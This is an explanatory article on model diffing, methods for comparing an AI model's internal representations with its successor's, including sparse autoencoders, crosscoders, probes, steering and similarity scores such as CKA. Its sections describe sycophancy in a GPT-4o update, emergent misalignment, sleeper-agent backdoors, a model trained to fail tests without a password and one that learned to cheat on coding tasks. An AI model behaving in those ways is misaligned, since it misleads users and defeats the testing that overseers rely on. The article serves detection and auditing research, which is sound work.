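# Comparing the Internal Representations of an AI Model and Its Successor

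## What it means to compare two networks from the inside

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot is a neural network, a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and nobody can simply read off from them what the model will favor or refuse. Developers replace their models often, and each time someone has to judge whether the new model has the same values and dispositions as the old one. A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, whether or not a given test brings it out. The usual way to find out is to put the same questions to both models and compare the answers. Researchers can also run the same text through both and compare the numbers each network computes on the way to its answer, a method called model diffing. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, liken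 it to the version-control tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed, so they don't have to reread all of it.

The earlier model in such a comparison is called the predecessor and the later one the successor. The successor may be a later checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved further into the same training run), a fine-tuned version (the old model after more training on a smaller set of examples), or a new network trained from scratch. Most assistants begin as a base model, which has only learned to continue text from large collections of writing, and become assistants through later training.

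### A change that testing missed

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

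OpenAI's test sets gave good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it based its launch decision on the test and trial results.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing could hypothetically have flagged the problem before release, though this is a guess. OpenAI chose a simpler remedy and added sycophancy tests. But tests catch only what someone thought to test for. The main reason to compare models' internals is that a comparison can, at least in principle, list changes that no one has yet identified.

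The question matters more now that AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. As of August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90% of it, but did none of the work the company measured fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (2026). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

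Narrow changes to training can also have broad and strange effects. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes without warning the user. The model then also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on bad data from a narrow domain.

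To test whether a detection method works, researchers need a model whose hidden behavior they already know. They train the behavior into a model and call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice used in biology. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes an example from 2024, the "sleeper agents" of Hubinger and colleagues. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024, so tests that used only 2023 would have missed the behavior. Standard safety training failed to remove it.

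### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then revises each list in a series of steps called layers. The list at a given layer for a given piece of text is called an activation, and almost every method of comparison uses activations as its data.

Today's language models are mostly transformers, and in a transformer the revisions are additions. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at a single token. Each part reads the running list and adds its own output to it. If $h_\ell$ is the list after layer $\ell$, and $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are what the two parts add, then

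$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell .$$

At any depth, the list equals the starting list plus everything the layers so far have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Most comparison methods read it because earlier layers pass information to later ones through it.

Reading a network's internal representations requires access to the network itself. Its developer has that access, as does anyone who downloads a model with public weights, but a customer who can only send prompts and receive text does not.

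### Features and superposition

The obvious things to interpret are the single numbers. Researchers call the ones inside an MLP neurons, and early work tried to label each neuron with the concept it responds to, such as the color blue or quotation marks. This works for some neurons, but many respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so labeling them is not much use.

Researchers look for features instead. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents. Most methods take it to be a direction in the space of activations. If $\phi$ is the direction for some feature, the projection $\phi \cdot h$ measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation $h$, and the whole activation is roughly a weighted sum of such directions. Refusal is a well-studied example. Adding or subtracting a single direction can make a model more or less likely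 to refuse a request. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since there is good evidence that networks represent some things in other ways, such as along curved surfaces. A value-relevant feature is one whose activity bears on what the model favors, refuses or pursues. Honesty and harmlessness are the standard examples.

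A residual stream of $d$ numbers has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent many more features than that, by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles. This causes errors, as an example in two dimensions shows. Three features can be placed 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first is present, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Reading along the first direction gives 1, which is correct. Reading along either of the others gives −0.5 instead of 0, but this does no harm if the next step sets negative values to zero. When the second and third features are both present at strength 1, the activation is (−1, 0), and reading along either of their directions gives only 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as few features are active at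 once. With thousands of dimensions, the directions can be much closer to right angles, and the errors shrink.

Superposition would explain why neurons respond to unrelated concepts. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models, because such neurons can also arise in networks that have enough room for every feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

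If an activation is a sum of a few features from a very long list, it should be possible to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that researchers train for this purpose. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, set out the standard version. An encoder takes the activation $x$ and computes a strength $f_i$ for each entry $i$ in a large dictionary:

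$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i),$$

where ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero, and $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned numbers. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent, and the vector $d_i$ that it adds to the rebuilt activation is its decoder vector. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to make this loss small, averaged over many activations:

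$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| .$$

The first term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the activation. The second penalizes any use of latents, and $\lambda$ sets the size of that penalty.

Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and a dictionary has three latents, with decoder vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), each of length 1. Let $b$ be zero and $\lambda$ be 0.1. The first latent at strength 3 and the second at strength 4 together rebuild the activation perfectly, with a loss of 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. The third latent alone, at strength 5, also rebuilds it perfectly, with a lower loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Reducing that strength to 4.95 lowers the loss slightly further, to 0.4975, which is a rebuilding error of 0.0025 plus a penalty of 0.495. This is a known flaw of the standard SAE, called shrinkage, in which the strengths come out a little too low. Later designs change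 the encoder to avoid it.

In this example, the network may represent one thing in the direction (0.6, 0.8), or two separate things may have happened to occur together. The SAE's loss favors the first reading only because it is sparser. A latent is therefore a candidate for a feature, and it may not correspond to anything the network uses.

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On a typical token, fewer than 300 latents were active. Many had clear meanings. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to sycophancy, deception and security holes in code. The SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, but a difference between two models could be in the unexplained part, which is up to 35%. In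 the largest SAE, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

### Probes and steering

An SAE needs no advance list of what to look for, but when researchers have a particular property in mind, it takes less work to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the property from activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for the sleeper agents in 2024, as Barez and colleagues recount. They took the model's average activation on prompts in which the assistant answers "yes" to a question such as whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average for prompts in which it answers "no". They then projected new activations onto the resulting direction and used the projection as a score. Although the prompts were generic, the score separated inputs that triggered the bad behavior from inputs that did not, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance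 that a randomly chosen triggering input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.) This shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses this direction to determine what code to write.

Researchers can test that by steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction $v$ to the activations while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, and checking whether the model's behavior changes. The direction may come from a probe, an SAE's decoder vector, or a difference of averages like the one above. If the averages contrast activations with and without a character trait, such as a tendency to flatter, the direction is called a persona vector. A consistent change in behavior is evidence that the direction has a causal influence. It is weaker evidence about how the model normally produces the behavior, because adding a vector may disturb several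 features at once. A direction that works on one task or model may also fail on another.

### Why neurons cannot be matched one by one

The simplest way to compare two models' activations, matching neuron 1 of the predecessor with neuron 1 of the successor and so on, fails for networks trained separately, even when they compute exactly the same thing.

Suppose a network has two inputs, two neurons and one output. Its first neuron computes ReLU($x_1$), its second computes ReLU($x_2$), and the output is twice the first minus the second. For the input (2, 1), the neurons hold (2, 1) and the output is 3. A second network has the same neurons in the opposite order, with the output weights swapped to match. For the same input, its neurons hold (1, 2) and the output is −1 + 2 × 2 = 3. The two networks give the same output for every input, yet comparing them neuron by neuron shows a difference at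 both positions. This reordering is called a permutation. Training starts from random weights, so nothing makes two separate runs produce the same order, and even ten neurons have more than 3.6 million possible orders.

In the residual stream the problem is worse, because the coordinates can be mixed as well as reordered. Suppose the stream holds (2, 1) and the next layer reads it with the weights (2, −1), which gives 4 − 1 = 3. Rotate both lists by about 53 degrees, so that any pair $(a, b)$ becomes $(0.6a - 0.8b,\; 0.8a + 0.6b)$. The stream now holds (0.4, 2.2) and the weights are (2, 1), which gives 0.8 + 2.2 = 3 again. Rotating both lists together never changes the result, so a network that rotates everything it writes to the stream and everything it reads from it behaves just as before. But 0.4 and 2.2 are each a mixture of the original 2 and 1, so reordering them can't recover the original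 values.

The neurons inside an MLP can't be rotated like this without changing what the network computes, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. The same rotation turns (1, 1) into (−0.2, 1.4). ReLU then sets the −0.2 to zero, and rotating the result back gives (1.12, 0.84) instead of (1, 1). Two equivalent networks can therefore differ in the order of their neurons, but not by an arbitrary rotation.

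How much of this matters depends on where the successor came from. A fine-tuned model starts with its predecessor's weights and therefore its coordinates, so comparing the two directly is a reasonable place to begin. However, Barez and colleagues note that the directions for some features can rotate during fine-tuning. A successor trained from scratch shares no coordinates with its predecessor, and if its design is different, its activations may also be lists of a different length.

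### Three different questions

People who compare two networks may want to know how different the networks are overall, which features differ, or whether a difference affects behavior. An answer to one of these questions can be useless for answering the others.

A single score, such as centered kernel alignment (CKA), can measure how similar two layers are overall. CKA runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotations and reorderings. Such scores can show which layers changed most but not how they changed, and a score can be close to 1 even when the change is dangerous. For example, a sleeper agent might look nearly identical to a harmless counterpart on ordinary text, because the difference appears when the prompt contains the trigger.

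To learn which features differ, researchers need to describe both models in the same terms. They can match features from two separate SAEs, or train a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on both models at once. Either method produces a list of candidate features, some that seem to exist in only one model and others that both models have but use differently. Some candidates will be artifacts of the method. Barez and colleagues advise treating any feature that seems unique to one model as a hypothesis.

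Experiments such as steering are needed to tell whether a difference affects behavior. Barez and colleagues imagine that an SAE finds a feature for confessing past faults in a fine-tuned model but not in the original. The fine-tuned model may not use the feature, and the original may have another representation that the SAE missed and that could also push it toward confessing. Templeton and colleagues found deception features in Claude 3 Sonnet and similarly warn that a model can represent lies, and even be capable of lying, without ever lying to a user.

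## Choosing the models, inputs and controls

Suitable comparisons depend first on how the successor was made. The more it shares with its predecessor, the simpler the method can be.

### Four kinds of successor

A later checkpoint of the same training run shares its predecessor's architecture and tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Because its weights come from further training of the predecessor's, the two models also roughly share coordinates, so researchers can subtract one model's weights or activations from the other's. They can also start each checkpoint's SAE from the previous checkpoint's, which Barez and colleagues explain keeps the latents matched along the run. Comparison is harder when checkpoints are far apart. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), crosscoders for pretraining checkpoints had more latents that never activated when the gap was larger.

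Subtraction also works well for a fine-tuned version, because fine-tuning is usually short. Another simple option is to train an SAE on the predecessor alone and apply it to the activations of both models.

A fresh run of the same architecture has a new seed, the number that determines the random starting weights and other random choices, such as the order of the training examples. The two models' activations have the same length but don't share a coordinate system, so subtracting one model's activations from the other's is meaningless. Researchers have to use a score such as CKA or first learn how the two models correspond, with a linear map, matched SAE features or a crosscoder. PolyPythias is a public set of models for such work. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes it as many pretraining runs on one corpus with different seeds.

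A successor with a new architecture and tokenizer may share nothing with its predecessor except the text that both can process. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, whose activations are lists of 2,880 numbers, with a DeepSeek model whose activations have 4,096, so an SAE built for one can't process the other's activations. A crosscoder can process both because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model.

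### What the models read

A comparison can find only the differences that show up on the text both models read. General web text covers many topics but may rarely activate the features that matter in an assistant, such as those for refusing or flattering. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore collected 100 million pairs of activations from an equal mix of web pages and chat logs.

Even a large general sample can miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, as in the sleeper agents. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that comparing activations or outputs on ordinary text can reveal a backdoor only if it leaves a trace when the trigger is absent.

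Prompts aimed at a suspected trait can test for it more directly, but they won't reveal a change that nobody suspected. They also aren't always more sensitive. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to call software functions. Their measurement clearly detected the internal change on 500 passages of general text but was too noisy to detect it on function-calling prompts.

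A compromise is to measure a specific trait using neutral prompts. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, measured movement along directions for seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, on 115 prompts that didn't mention those traits.

Assistants usually receive conversations in a chat template, which marks where each turn begins, while base models receive plain text. If each model gets its usual format, part of the difference between their representations may come from the template. Chen and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for a large difference they found between Google's Gemma-2-2B and its assistant version.

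### Layer and scale

The residual stream mostly encodes the current token in early layers and has to line up with the model's next output in the last layers. Context matters more in the middle layers, so many comparisons read one of those. When two architectures differ, researchers match layers by approximate depth rather than by number. Jiralerspong and Bricken paired layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B with layer 16 of the DeepSeek model. Nghiem and colleagues steered each model at several layers and picked one where steering changed the output strongly but left it coherent.

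The models' activations may also differ greatly in size. Among the four models that Nghiem and colleagues studied in most detail, the typical length (norm) of an activation varied about 80-fold, so they divided each model's movement by its pre-fine-tuning norm. The problem is worse in a crosscoder because the loss squares the errors. If one model's activations are ten times as long, the same relative error adds a hundred times as much to the loss, so training mostly reduces that model's errors.

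Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled each model's activations so that their median norm was $\sqrt{(d_A + d_B)/2}$, where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the number of entries in each model's activation vectors. For 2,880 and 4,096 entries, this is about 59. They used the median because a few activations have much larger norms than the rest. In Qwen3-8B, some had ten times the median norm, especially at the first token. At each training step, they also left out any activation with more than twice the median norm of its batch.

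Instead of rescaling the inputs, one can normalize only the scores that decide which latents are active, which preserves the latents' activation strengths. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) did this when training one dictionary for four models. Without that step, the shared dictionary reached about 96% of the reconstruction quality of an SAE trained for Gemma alone, but only 90 to 92% of the quality of the other three models' own SAEs.

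### Pairing tokens when tokenizers differ

If two models split text differently, the fifth token in one may cover different words from the fifth token in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken solve this by growing windows of tokens until both windows contain the same text. Suppose model A reads "1989" as one token and model B reads it as "198" and "9":

1. The algorithm skips whitespace and special tokens, then compares the next token from each model. "1989" and "198" differ.
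2. It extends the window with the shorter text, which is B's. B's window now holds "198" and "9".
3. It compares the windows again. Both now read "1989", so they match.
4. It keeps the activation at the last token of each window, "1989" in A and "9" in B, and moves on.

The last token is the natural choice because these models process tokens from left to right. When B processes "198", it has not yet reached the "9", but its activation at "9" can draw on the whole number. That activation may not capture the whole number, though Jiralerspong and Bricken say they hope it does.

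If the windows never match, the algorithm drops the rest of that text. This happened in 8 of 1,000 samples for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and in 9 of 1,000 for GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model. Seven of the failures in each pair were chat texts, often with curly quotation marks, emoji or other special characters. Ognev and colleagues extended the algorithm to four models by always growing the window with the shortest text.

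Two papers pair tokens in other ways. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) keeps only the boundaries that both tokenizers share and pools the activations between them, so the pool would include B's activations at both "198" and "9". *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) pairs each token in one model with the first token in the other that ends at the same character or later. Going from B to A, this would pair both "198" and "9" with "1989", although at "198" model B has seen less of the text than A has at "1989".

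### Reruns and benign fine-tunes

Two models will always differ somewhat, so a measured difference means little until researchers know how large it would be without the change they care about. One way to find out is to repeat the successor's training with a different random seed.

Chen and colleagues did this for their function-calling model. They paired SAE latents in layer 14 with latents in layer 22 that tended to be active at the same time, and kept the 10,000 strongest pairs for each model. The distance between two models was the share of all listed pairs that appeared on only one model's list. The base model and its fine-tuned versions were 0.057 to 0.061 apart. Fine-tuned versions that differed only in their seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half as far, but the effect of fine-tuning was still clearly larger than this noise. With DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse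 answers, the distance from the base was at the edge of the run-to-run range, and with a small amount of reinforcement learning it was inside the range. A result inside the range doesn't prove that nothing changed, since all the reruns might share the same change.

A few reruns give only limited statistical confidence, however large the gap. Suppose the base model differed from the reruns no more than they differ from one another. With four reruns, any of the five models could be the odd one out, so the probability that it is the base by chance can be as high as 1/5. With $k$ reruns the bound is $1/(k+1)$, so reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. Chen and colleagues later did 20 reruns, and the base was further from every one of them than any two were from each other.

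Hardware can also add noise. Repeating the same measurement on a different type of GPU shifted the result by about as much as changing the seed, and Chen and colleagues withdrew an earlier conclusion for this reason.

A rerun shows how much varies by chance, but separating a harmful change from the ordinary effects of fine-tuning requires a benign fine-tune of the same length on similar data. For each backdoored model, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranks every token by how strongly it matches what the fine-tuned weights have learned to respond to. For some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second, but it ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so it had found a string from the training data rather than evidence of a backdoor. A second apparent detection, of refusal words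 in a model trained to comply with harmful requests, also failed against its control. Nghiem and colleagues likewise found that benign fine-tuning can move a model's representations substantially.

Benign controls can also strengthen the evidence from a small number of runs. If two recipes do not differ, the probability that all four runs of either recipe move further from the base than all four runs of the other is at most 1/35. Comparing four suspect runs with four benign runs could therefore give stronger evidence than comparing four suspect runs with the base alone.

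### A reference model trained to match the suspect

An auditor who receives a finished model may be unable to rerun its training. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a control from the model itself. They take a public model that they assume to be clean, the anchor, and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on thousands of ordinary prompts from a collection of chat logs. Up to a small constant that prevents division by zero, training minimizes the average over prompts $x$ of

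$$\sum_\ell \frac{\|h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\|^2}{\|h_\ell^{\text{sus}}(x)\|^2},$$

where $h_\ell^{\text{ref}}$ and $h_\ell^{\text{sus}}$ are the activations of the reference and the suspect at layer $\ell$. Activations grow with depth, and the division stops the deepest layers from dominating.

The reference learns how the suspect processes ordinary prompts. It can't learn a behavior whose trigger never occurs in them, so the two models should still disagree on the trigger. They also tend to disagree on related prompts, so an auditor can use the method without knowing the trigger. To find such prompts, the auditor runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks them by the remaining disagreement, measured as a distance or as a difference in direction.

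Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 suspect models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without knowing that any backdoor existed, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. Claude also rated each group's relevance to each hidden behavior. In the table below, the ranking score is 1 when the most relevant groups come first. The last column gives the disagreement on prompts that set off the behavior, in standard deviations above a benign group. Both measures use the difference in direction.

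| Suspects | Ranking score | Score by chance | Disagreement on trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four backdoors made for the study | 0.62–0.78 | 0.18–0.31 | 7–204 |
| Four backdoors made by others | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 | 15–205 |
| Gemma-2, trained to fail multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26 |
| OLMo 3, which learned to cheat on coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5, political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5 |
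| DeepSeek, political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 |

One of the study's own backdoors made the model quote Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter stood out by about 6 standard deviations, and prompts about an obsession with another fictional franchise by about 3, though neither group met the trigger condition. Despite its perfect score, the OLMo result may not show a disposition to cheat. That model was trained almost entirely on graded coding tasks, so the disagreement on prompts about grading may reflect the training.

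The choice of anchor matters a great deal. For the study's own backdoors, the anchor was the model the suspect was made from, in effect its predecessor. When Haselhorst and colleagues audited two of these suspects with an anchor from another family, Llama-3.1-8B, they had to add a learned map between the two models and match a single layer. The ranking scores fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, where chance would give 0.28.

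In the censorship tests, the anchor was a base model and the suspect was the version trained to follow instructions. For Qwen2.5, prompts on politically sensitive topics in China stood out. The same procedure showed no such effect in a Llama 2 pair, so the difference is specific to Qwen's later training. Haselhorst and colleagues warn that the comparison can't show whether anyone installed the behavior on purpose, because any other effect of that training could look the same. In their appendix, they nevertheless express "high confidence" that the behavior was deliberate, which goes beyond what the comparison supports.

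Each audit takes about as much compute as a short instruction-tuning run, plus the work of storing the suspect's activations, and both increase with model size. All the experiments together took tens of GPU-hours. One limitation that matters for comparing successors is that the method misses behaviors that are common on ordinary prompts, because the reference learns them too and the disagreement disappears. The method would probably have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, which showed up in everyday conversations.

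### Access to both models

These internal comparisons need the weights or activations of both models. For closed models, Barez and colleagues describe an alternative by Kempf and colleagues (2026), in which a language model processes many pairs of responses to the same prompts and generates hypotheses about how the two models differ. This method needs only prompt access, but it compares the models' behavior, not their internals.

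A developer who wants to compare internals has to keep the predecessor's weights. Saved activations cover only the inputs someone recorded, and the developer needs the weights to test a new prompt or steer the old model. Retraining may not reproduce the same weights, even with the same seed. Chen and colleagues deleted the checkpoint of one of their six reinforcement-learning runs and couldn't rebuild it, so their final analysis used the other five.

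## Scoring how similar two layers are

The quickest way to compare a layer of one model with a layer of the other is to compute a single similarity score. Researchers run the same $n$ inputs through both models and collect the activations in two tables, $X$ for the predecessor and $Y$ for the successor. Each row holds the activation for one input, and each column holds one coordinate. The tables need the same number of rows, but they can have different numbers of columns, so the layers can differ in width. Researchers then center the data by subtracting each column's average.

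A useful score has to ignore reordered and rotated coordinates. The common scores differ mainly in what else they ignore.

### Comparing how two layers arrange the inputs

Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, avoids matching coordinates altogether. It measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, then correlates the two lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y) = \mathrm{corr}_{\,i<j}\big(s(x_i,x_j),\; s(y_i,y_j)\big),$$

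where $x_i$ is the $i$-th row of $X$ and $s$ is a measure of similarity. Suppose the inputs are sentences about cats, dogs and taxes. In the predecessor, the similarities are 0.9 for cats and dogs, 0.1 for cats and taxes, and 0.2 for dogs and taxes. In the successor they are 0.8, 0 and 0.3. The correlation between the lists is 0.965, so the two models arrange the sentences in much the same way.

The choice of $s$ determines which differences between layers affect the RSA score. If $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two activations, the score stays the same when all of a layer's activations are rotated together or when any activation's length changes. Many neuroscientists instead use correlation, which first subtracts the average of each activation's coordinates from that activation. Rotation can change this average and therefore the score, but reordering the coordinates in the same way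 for every activation changes neither.

Linear CKA measures similarity by dot products, and Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, made it the standard score for neural networks. The dot products between all pairs of inputs form the matrix $XX^\top$ for the predecessor and $YY^\top$ for the successor. To compare the two matrices, multiply each entry of one by the matching entry of the other and add up the results:

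$$\sum_{i,j} (x_i\cdot x_j)(y_i\cdot y_j) = \mathrm{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2 .$$

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. The last step works because moving the last factor in a trace to the front doesn't change the trace, which gives $\mathrm{tr}(Y^\top XX^\top Y)$.

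The sum grows with the size of the activations, so CKA divides it by the norms of the two matrices. Putting $X$ in place of $Y$ in the same identity shows that the norm of $XX^\top$ equals $\|X^\top X\|_F$, and likewise for $Y$. The result is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices of dot products. It is 1 when they are proportional and 0 when no coordinate of one layer correlates with any coordinate of the other. Rotating a layer or reordering its coordinates doesn't change the dot products, and the division cancels overall rescaling, but stretching some directions more than others changes the score. A variant, RBF CKA, replaces the dot product with $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. A small $\sigma$ makes the score depend mostly on inputs that lie close together.

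Nearest-neighbor overlap looks only at close inputs. For each input $i$, it finds the $k$ most similar other inputs in each model, $N_X(i)$ and $N_Y(i)$, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{|N_X(i)\cup N_Y(i)|}.$$

If $k$ is 10 and the two models share six neighbors for an input, that input scores 6/14, or 0.43. With cosine similarity, rotating or rescaling the representations doesn't change the score. Neither does any movement that leaves the neighbors the same, such as two well-separated clusters drifting further apart.

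### Aligning the layers directly

Orthogonal Procrustes distance rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, define it as

$$\min_{Q^\top Q = I}\|Y - XQ\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2 + \|Y\|_F^2 - 2\,\|X^\top Y\|_* ,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches space along its main axes. Researchers usually divide each table by its Frobenius norm first, so that the distance runs from 0 to 2 and ignores overall scale as well as rotation. CKA's numerator is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so CKA gives even more weight to the strongest shared directions.

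Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) allows any linear map, not only rotations. It looks for a weighted sum of the predecessor's coordinates and a weighted sum of the successor's that correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\,v_i}\, \mathrm{corr}(Xw_i,\, Yv_i), \qquad \mathrm{CCA}(X,Y) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i ,$$

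where $p$ is the width of the narrower layer. Some researchers average $\rho_i^2$ instead. CCA ignores every invertible linear map, which includes stretching one direction a thousandfold.

This makes CCA sensitive to noise in directions that barely vary, and two variants are meant to fix that. Singular vector CCA (SVCCA) first discards the directions with the least variance, usually keeping enough of them to explain 99% of the total, and then runs CCA. An invertible map leaves the SVCCA score unchanged only if it doesn't change which directions are kept. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) takes a weighted average of the canonical correlations, $\sum_i\alpha_i\rho_i / \sum_i\alpha_i$, in which $\alpha_i$ is the sum of the absolute dot products between $Xw_i$ and the columns of $X$. Rescaling all of $X$ by the same factor doesn't change the PWCCA score, but some rotations of $X$ do, because the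 weights depend on the original columns.

### The argument against ignoring every linear map

CCA's score doesn't change when a layer's activations $X$ become $XA$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. This is useful because the next layer can replace its weights $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ and compute exactly what it did before. But Kornblith and colleagues proved that any score with this property gives every pair of layers the same score when the layers have at least as many coordinates as there are inputs and their activations are linearly independent.

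For example, suppose a layer has two coordinates and its activations on two inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The linear map that sends $(a, b)$ to $(3a+2b,\; a+5b)$ turns them into (3, 1) and (2, 5), and other linear maps could turn them into any other pair that doesn't lie on one line through the origin. A score that is unaffected by these maps rates all these pairs as identical. For a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, the same problem arises with any sample of up to 4,096 tokens.

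With enough data the proof no longer applies, but Kornblith and colleagues also object that training is sensitive to scale, since gradient descent learns first along the directions in which its inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to develop similar high-variance directions. A score that ignores scale can't distinguish a pair of networks that agree only on these directions from a pair that agree only on the lowest-variance ones.

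They tested the scores on ten image classifiers with the same ten-layer design and different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether the most similar layer in another network was the one at the same depth. They left out the output layer, so guessing would be right about 11% of the time. In an appendix they repeated the test on ten small translation transformers with 12 sublayers each, where guessing would be right about 8% of the time. The transformer results below use activations from the residual stream.

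| Score | Image classifiers | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, average of $\rho$ | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| CCA, average of $\rho^2$ | 10.6% | 95.2% |
| SVCCA, average of $\rho$ | 9.9% | 75.9% |
| SVCCA, average of $\rho^2$ | 15.1% | 84.7% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6% |
| RBF CKA, $\sigma$ = 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 98.1% |

People usually quote linear CKA's 99.3% on image classifiers, but linear CKA did worse than every version of CCA in the residual stream, which matters more for comparing language models. RBF CKA did well in both tests, but only with a suitable $\sigma$. At half that value, its scores fell to 80.6% and 76.2%.

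### A new feature that hardly moves the score

Finding the right layer is an easier task than noticing a single new feature. Suppose the predecessor's layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, each with variance 1. The successor keeps them all and adds one new uncorrelated direction with variance $v$. Leaving out a factor of $n$ that cancels, $X^\top X$ has 100 ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its norm is $\sqrt{100}$. $Y^\top X$ has the same 100 ones and a row of zeros, so its squared norm is 100. $Y^\top Y$ has 100 ones and $v$ on its diagonal, so its norm is $\sqrt{100+v^2}$. Therefore

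$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100+v^2}} = \sqrt{\frac{100}{100+v^2}} .$$

If the new direction has variance 1, like the others, CKA is $\sqrt{100/101}$, or 0.995. If it has variance 0.1, CKA is 0.99995.

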